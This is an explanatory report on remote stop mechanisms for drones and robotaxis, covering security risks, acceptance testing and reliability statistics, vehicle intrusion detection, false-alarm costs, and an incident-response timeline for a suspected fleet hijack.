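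A lawful access route is a built-in way for authorities to take control of a drone or car or order it to stop. The main argument for one is that it could stop a vehicle whose operator can't or won't. It could bring a drone down gently, without jamming anyone else. Noh and colleagues proposed that a drone traffic-management system should track every low-flying drone and directly control any that left its registered route. Rout and Kumar ask how a regulator could be built into drone networks, and note that current drones lack the hardware and software for secure enforcement. A European police technology network proposed putting a remote stopping device in every new car, in a plan that became public in 2014, but no EU requirement followed.

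The security objection to a remote stop mechanism is that other people will find it and use it. Intruders did this with a phone network in 2004 and 2005, when they used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's network to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

The Chinese manufacturer DJI designed its drones to broadcast their position and their pilot's so that police could find them. In 2023, German researchers showed that these broadcasts were unencrypted and that anyone with suitable radio equipment could read them. The broadcasts revealed only information, but a similar flaw in a system that accepted commands could let a stranger land every drone in range.

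Better encryption would have prevented the DJI flaw, but remote access shared by thousands of police agencies would still be only as secure as the least secure agency. Every country where the vehicle is sold could also demand access.

A lawful access route is worth the risk only if it would work on the vehicles that the police most need to stop. It often wouldn't work on an attacker's drone, because the attacker can build the drone from parts or replace its software. Most hobbyists' drones would have a working route, but the police can already take over many of those drones or find their pilots. The extra benefit looks too small to justify a route into every drone.

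The case is better for robotaxis, which are harder to build at home and usually already have a remote stop. Suppose an emergency fleet-wide stop needs three of five keys. The company holds two, and three independent outside bodies hold one each. The outside bodies could then stop the fleet together if the company refused or had lost control, but no single police force, employee or hacker with one stolen key could.

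The stop units would need a way to receive that order without going through the company's servers. Even then, if the company were the attacker, it could remove the units at its depot, and the police would again have to rely on barriers and boxing vehicles in.

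## Testing the remote stop and using it in an emergency

A remote stop may go unused for years, so operators won't learn from everyday use whether it works. A reviewer should ask for records of tests on the actual vehicle, using the stop unit, keys and software that will go into service.

### Six acceptance tests

*Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), provides a good model for the order of testing. It covers flight termination on drones in lower-risk operations and calls for at least ten activations on a bench, ten with the system installed in a drone on the ground, and ten in flight at the lowest and highest operating heights, followed by the same flights at right angles. If any activation fails, the tester must find and record the cause, then restart from the bench. A car operator can follow the same sequence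 with a bench, a stationary car and a closed track.

In flight, testers may record the termination signal instead of cutting the motors, which saves the drone. This is acceptable because the ground tests must show the signal's real effect. On the US Army's test drone, the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds after the relay opened, a delay that a recording of the signal would not have shown.

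The figures below are starting points for a contract.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on command | Sends orders at each speed and in each kind of place where the vehicle will work, including the edge of radio coverage | 300 stops in a row without a failure, each within the specified distance (62 m for a car braking gently from 50 km/h, if the order takes a second to arrive) |
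| Main computer disabled | On a closed track, switches the main computer off, freezes it, then makes it keep commanding the vehicle to drive | The vehicle stops 30 times in a row in each condition |
| Lost link and false navigation | Cuts the link and supplies false positions, separately and together, at a shielded or licensed site | The vehicle carries out the planned response every time, and a drone never flies "home" using a false position |
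| Invalid orders | Sends forged, replayed and misaddressed orders, including just after a power cut, an update or a clock reset | The vehicle obeys none of them, logs them all, and still obeys the next genuine order |
| Trusted insider | Gives an employee with a real login a week to try to stop ten test vehicles without approval | At most one vehicle stops, and someone outside the employee's team receives an alarm within five minutes |
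| Fleet recovery | Stops 50 vehicles and returns them to service, while simulated vehicles bring the load on the servers up to 1,000 | All 50 are ready within two hours, and none restarts without a software check and its own valid order |

The insider should also try to talk a colleague into approving a false order. Two-person approval is worthless if the second person approves everything.

A reviewer should also ask what the supplier did not test. *Flight safety system analysis* (2011), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations on rocket launches, required designers to identify functions that nobody had tested or could test, and to account for human error and faulty test equipment. Designers also had to show that a single bent connector pin could not trigger the flight safety system or block it.

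### What a run of successful stops shows

If each stop fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 trials in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Therefore, 300 successful stops in a row support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 successful stops in a row.

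EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2023) calls for at least 30 activations of a drone parachute or similar safety device, all successful, to demonstrate 90% reliability. A device that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of passing.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a 1% failure rate to about 470. The tester can't discard the failure and carry on, because almost any system would eventually produce a long enough run of successes. If engineers change the design to fix the fault, the count should return to zero.

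A large number of tests can also include too few of the most dangerous situation. Aerospace Testing International's *Parachute system for Matrice drones validated at New York test site* describes 45 tests across five kinds of failure. If all 45 succeeded, they would support an overall failure rate below about 6.4%. But if the testers divided them equally, the nine tests of each kind would only support a rate below 28% for that kind. An operator should ask for the most tests in the situations where a failed stop would do the most harm.

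None of these trials measures how often the system stops a vehicle by mistake. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), draft guidance for rocket launches, defines reliability as both terminating a flight when required and not terminating one by accident. To support a rate below one false stop per 10,000 vehicle-hours, an operator needs about 30,000 vehicle-hours without a false stop, which would take ten test cars 125 days of running round the clock.

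Regular checks matter as much as the acceptance trials because a stop unit can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a unit fails on average once in 1,000 days. If staff check it once a year and repair any fault, it will be out of order about 16% of the time. With daily checks, the figure falls to about 0.05%. EASA requires a check before the first flight of the day at each site. It also requires testers to activate the system as many times as they expect it to be activated over the drone's life, so a drone that flies 250 days a year for four years needs a system that can survive at least 1,000 checks.

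### Why trials don't cover an attacker

These statistics assume that the trials resemble the situations in which the operator will use the stop. That is reasonable for accidental faults, such as a worn relay or a weak battery, but not for attacks, because an attacker looks for a situation in which the stop fails and then creates it.

If a stop unit wrongly accepts an old order in one situation out of a million, testers running 3,000 randomly chosen trials would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the flaw. An attacker who found it by studying the software could exploit it every time.

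A drone could pass a safety standard and still obey a forged order. CEN's *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification* (2026), a draft European standard for drones, has pass and fail criteria for flight termination but excludes IT security.

To assess resistance to attacks, a reviewer should ask for a report by an independent team that had the design documents, the source code and several weeks to try to break in. The report should list what the team tried as well as what it found, and the team should check that each repair works. Even a good report can't give a failure rate, and a software update can make it out of date.

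### How well vehicles detect intruders

An operator has to notice a hijacking before using a remote stop against it. Many intrusion detectors learn the normal pattern of messages on a car's internal wiring and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. Some watch the timing and order of messages, which works well against an intruder who adds extra ones. If the intruder blocks a genuine component's messages and sends fake ones with the same timing, the detector has to examine the messages' contents instead.

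Good results on one car may not carry over to another. In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) tested five attack detectors on seven public sets of recordings. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks detected and the share of normal traffic correctly passed, so guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 99.8% on the recordings its designers had used and 50% on another set. A second scored 90% on a Renault Clio and 50% on an Opel Astra with the same attack types.

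The recordings may have made some detectors look better than they are. In one widely used set, the attacks took place in a stationary car, while the normal traffic came from a moving one, so a detector could score well by learning to tell a parked car from a moving one. On the other hand, Koltai and colleagues deliberately avoided extensive tuning for each car, so a supplier that tuned its detector more carefully might do better. A buyer should therefore ask for results from its own model of vehicle.

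*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) reports error rates for five detectors on data from a real car running on rollers. The detectors wrongly flagged between 384 and 966 of the 450,554 normal messages. They missed between 1,638 and 3,781 of the 14,899 malicious ones (11–25%), and the detector with the fewest false alarms missed the most.

Even the lowest false-alarm rate, about 0.09%, is far too high for a detector to act on a single suspicious message. If a car's network carried 1,000 messages a second, that rate would produce about 50 false alarms a minute. A usable detector has to wait for several suspicious messages, so it responds more slowly.

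These figures may also overstate how well the detectors work, since the researchers trained and tested them on messages from the same recordings. When the researchers altered malicious messages to evade detection, some detectors missed more than 90% of them in certain tests. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked, which is knowledge that is hard to get but that an insider could have.

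### Responding before a person can

Most of these systems only raise an alarm. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that an alarm is too slow for vehicles that exchange warnings every 100 milliseconds, because the driving software will use a false warning before anyone can react. The vehicle therefore has to make the first response itself, and staff can decide what to do about the rest of the fleet.

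The first response can be milder than a full stop. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines three warning signs into a risk score from 0 to 1: a difference between planned and actual steering, an imminent collision, and unusual lidar data. Above 0.3, the system mixes the driving software's command with a safer one, such as a lower speed, and gives the safer command more weight as the risk rises.

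In a driving simulator, 34% of runs with falsified steering and speed commands still ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 62–75% for three other driving systems. With false lidar data, the figure was 11%, compared with 20–29%. This is an improvement, but far from enough to replace a remote stop. The simulated attacker changed the commands before they reached the safety system. An intruder could bypass that system by sending commands straight to the steering.

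### What false alarms cost

Suppose an operator has a much better detector, with one false alarm per 10,000 vehicle-hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars running round the clock logs 24,000 vehicle-hours a day, so staff would still get 2.4 false alarms a day, or 876 a year. If one real hijack happened in ten years and the detector caught it, there would be 8,760 false alarms for that one true alarm.

An alarm alone should therefore never trigger a fleet-wide stop, because the whole fleet would then stop more than twice a day. At that rate, it is acceptable to pull over one car while someone checks its cameras.

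Company networks have the same problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% were correctly triggered by suspicious-looking activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. The data come from a single large organisation, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

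In a vehicle fleet, a mechanic's diagnostic session could look like an intrusion and set off an alarm. It is safer to silence such alarms only for the car and hours in the workshop's schedule than to silence them permanently, which would let an attacker who imitated a mechanic go unnoticed.

Several alarms close together are much stronger evidence than a single alarm. If false alarms occurred independently at 2.4 a day, three within ten minutes would happen by chance only about once in eight years. A cluster therefore shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be a faulty update rather than an attack.

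### A suspected hijack, minute by minute

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 robotaxis in a city. One person can stop a single moving car, and two people together can stop up to 50 cars every ten minutes.

| Time | What staff learn | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Car A raises an alarm. It has missed a turn but reports that it is on its planned route. | Check its cameras and phone the passenger, who says it is going the wrong way |
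| 18:01 | Car A ignores an order to pull over. | Order its separate stop unit to brake, and wait for the wheel sensor to confirm that it is stationary |
| 18:02 | Cars B and C raise the same alarm. B is heading for a street market, and C is empty on a quiet road. | Bring in a second person to approve further orders; stop B, then C; give the police all three positions |
| 18:05 | All three cars received new software at one depot last night, as did 37 others. | Block updates and suspend the depot's logins; order the 37 to set down their passengers and park |
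| 18:10 | City traffic cameras show A, B and C standing still. The other 960 cars look normal. | Keep the 960 running and watch them closely; send crews to the three; inform the maker and regulator |
| 18:20 | All 37 cars have parked, and no new alarms have come in. | Immobilise all 40 and begin the investigation |

Staff stop Car A before they know the cause because a mistaken stop would probably delay one passenger by a few minutes, while a hijacked car could hurt someone before they find the cause. They stop B before C because B is closer to people. They need better evidence before stopping the other 37, and the shared update provides it.

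At 18:05 the cause could still be a faulty update. Software that differs from the approved version, an order that nobody on duty gave, or a login from an unusual place would suggest an attack. If the cars stopped together just after a network failure, a fault is more likely than an attack. None of these signs is conclusive, because an attacker can imitate a fault.

The second channel must not depend on systems that the intruder may control. Two screens that show data from the same server count as one source. The passenger's own phone, a city camera and a police officer at the scene are independent of that server. Staff also need important phone numbers on paper, in case the intruder has disabled their email and internal directory.

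The operator should widen the stop if a car outside the group of 40 shows the same signs, if a stop unit fails to confirm that its car is stationary, or if investigators find an intruder on the back-end servers. The operator would then recall the other 960 cars in stages. If someone is driving cars at people, the emergency key holders should lift the limit and order the whole fleet to brake.

The operator should tell the police and passengers first, then the city's traffic controllers if cars are blocking roads. The maker can warn other operators that use the same software. Legal reporting deadlines vary, so the operator should look them up in advance and name the person who will meet them.

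### Returning vehicles to service

Technicians should copy each affected car's memory and logs before reinstalling any software, because reinstalling can destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in.

In an experiment described in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a self-driving system detected a malicious update in 0.030 seconds and restored a trusted version in another 0.002 seconds. Restoring software this quickly could keep a car under control during an attack, but it doesn't close the route that the intruder used, so the attacker can try again if the depot's update system is still compromised.

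The operator should therefore find and close that route, and replace any keys the intruder could have used, before restarting the 40 cars. If nobody can find the cause, those cars should stay out of service.

The first few cars should return to service with a safety driver aboard, but a short trial proves little. Five cars that run for 24 hours without trouble provide 120 vehicle-hours, which is only enough to suggest that faults occur less than about once every 40 vehicle-hours. The decision to restart should depend mainly on whether investigators have found and fixed the cause. Someone who isn't responsible for the service's revenue should make that decision, because every hour of delay costs the operator money.
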